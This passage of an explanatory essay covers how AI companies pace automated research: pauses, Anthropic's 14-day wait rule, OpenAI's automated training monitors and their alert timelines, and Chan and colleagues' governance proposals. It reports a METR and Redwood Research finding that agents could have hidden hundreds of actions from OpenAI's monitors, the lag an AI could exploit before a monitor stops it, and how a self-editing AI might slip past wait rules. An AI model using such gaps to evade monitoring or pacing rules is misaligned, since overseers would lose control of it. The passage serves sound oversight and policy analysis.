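The companies were therefore able to interrupt staged research, at least while people still ran most of it, but they chose when to stop and restart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or can check when the run begins. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because the company's October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its business.

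The pauses were short compared with the pace of research. On 12 September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. METR was reviewing Anthropic at the time and later found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR thinks the pace could increase further by default.

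Stopping an AI in time also depends on noticing what it is doing. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to examine what its most capable models do during training and tests that involve tools. The monitors use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity they watch. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the hour these two steps can take, an AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do about two days' thinking.

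The monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning reveals what the model intends. Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, write that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

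### Rules for automated research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Anthropic will therefore wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. He considers a general halt to AI development neither workable nor desirable.

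A compulsory wait would have the greatest effect when research was fastest. If a round of improvement took about 31 days, as in the earlier example, a 14-day wait would make it about one and a half times as long, and a 90-day wait nearly four times as long. The actual delay would be smaller because the company could keep using its older model in the meantime. But the new model could not speed up the research until the wait was over, so each round would last at least as long as the wait, and people would have time to test each model.

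Anthropic's rule exempts work on alignment and security, and the company decides which projects qualify. A method that trains honest models more efficiently might do the same for capable ones, so the limits of the exemption will often be unclear. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that careless developers can make AI much more dangerous, but doubts that care and moderate caution are enough, and calls even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

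Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, since it would move faster than lawmaking normally does. They set three priorities:

- Governments should find out how far companies have automated their research. Companies could report how much AI contributes, how fast their models are improving, how they supervise AI researchers and what has gone wrong. Independent auditors could test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.
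- Governments should develop ways to control the pace and direction of research. They could require working safeguards before a company expands automated research, arrange with data centres to stop particular projects, and prepare methods for checking that other countries keep to an agreement. They could also pay for more alignment research.
- Governments should prepare for the effects on society. This includes emergency plans for a loss of control, defences against AI-designed diseases, and limits on how officials may use AI themselves.

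Some of these powers would be dangerous if misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. Slowing research also delays its benefits, including new medical treatments.

Most of the proposals assume staged research, in which a company trains a new model, tests it and then decides whether to use it. An AI that edited its own weights might not produce a separate new model, so a rule that requires a wait after training might never take effect. Chan and colleagues also suggest a limit on how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period. That limit would cover self-rewriting too, but enforcing it would require measuring those capabilities faster than the AI could improve them.
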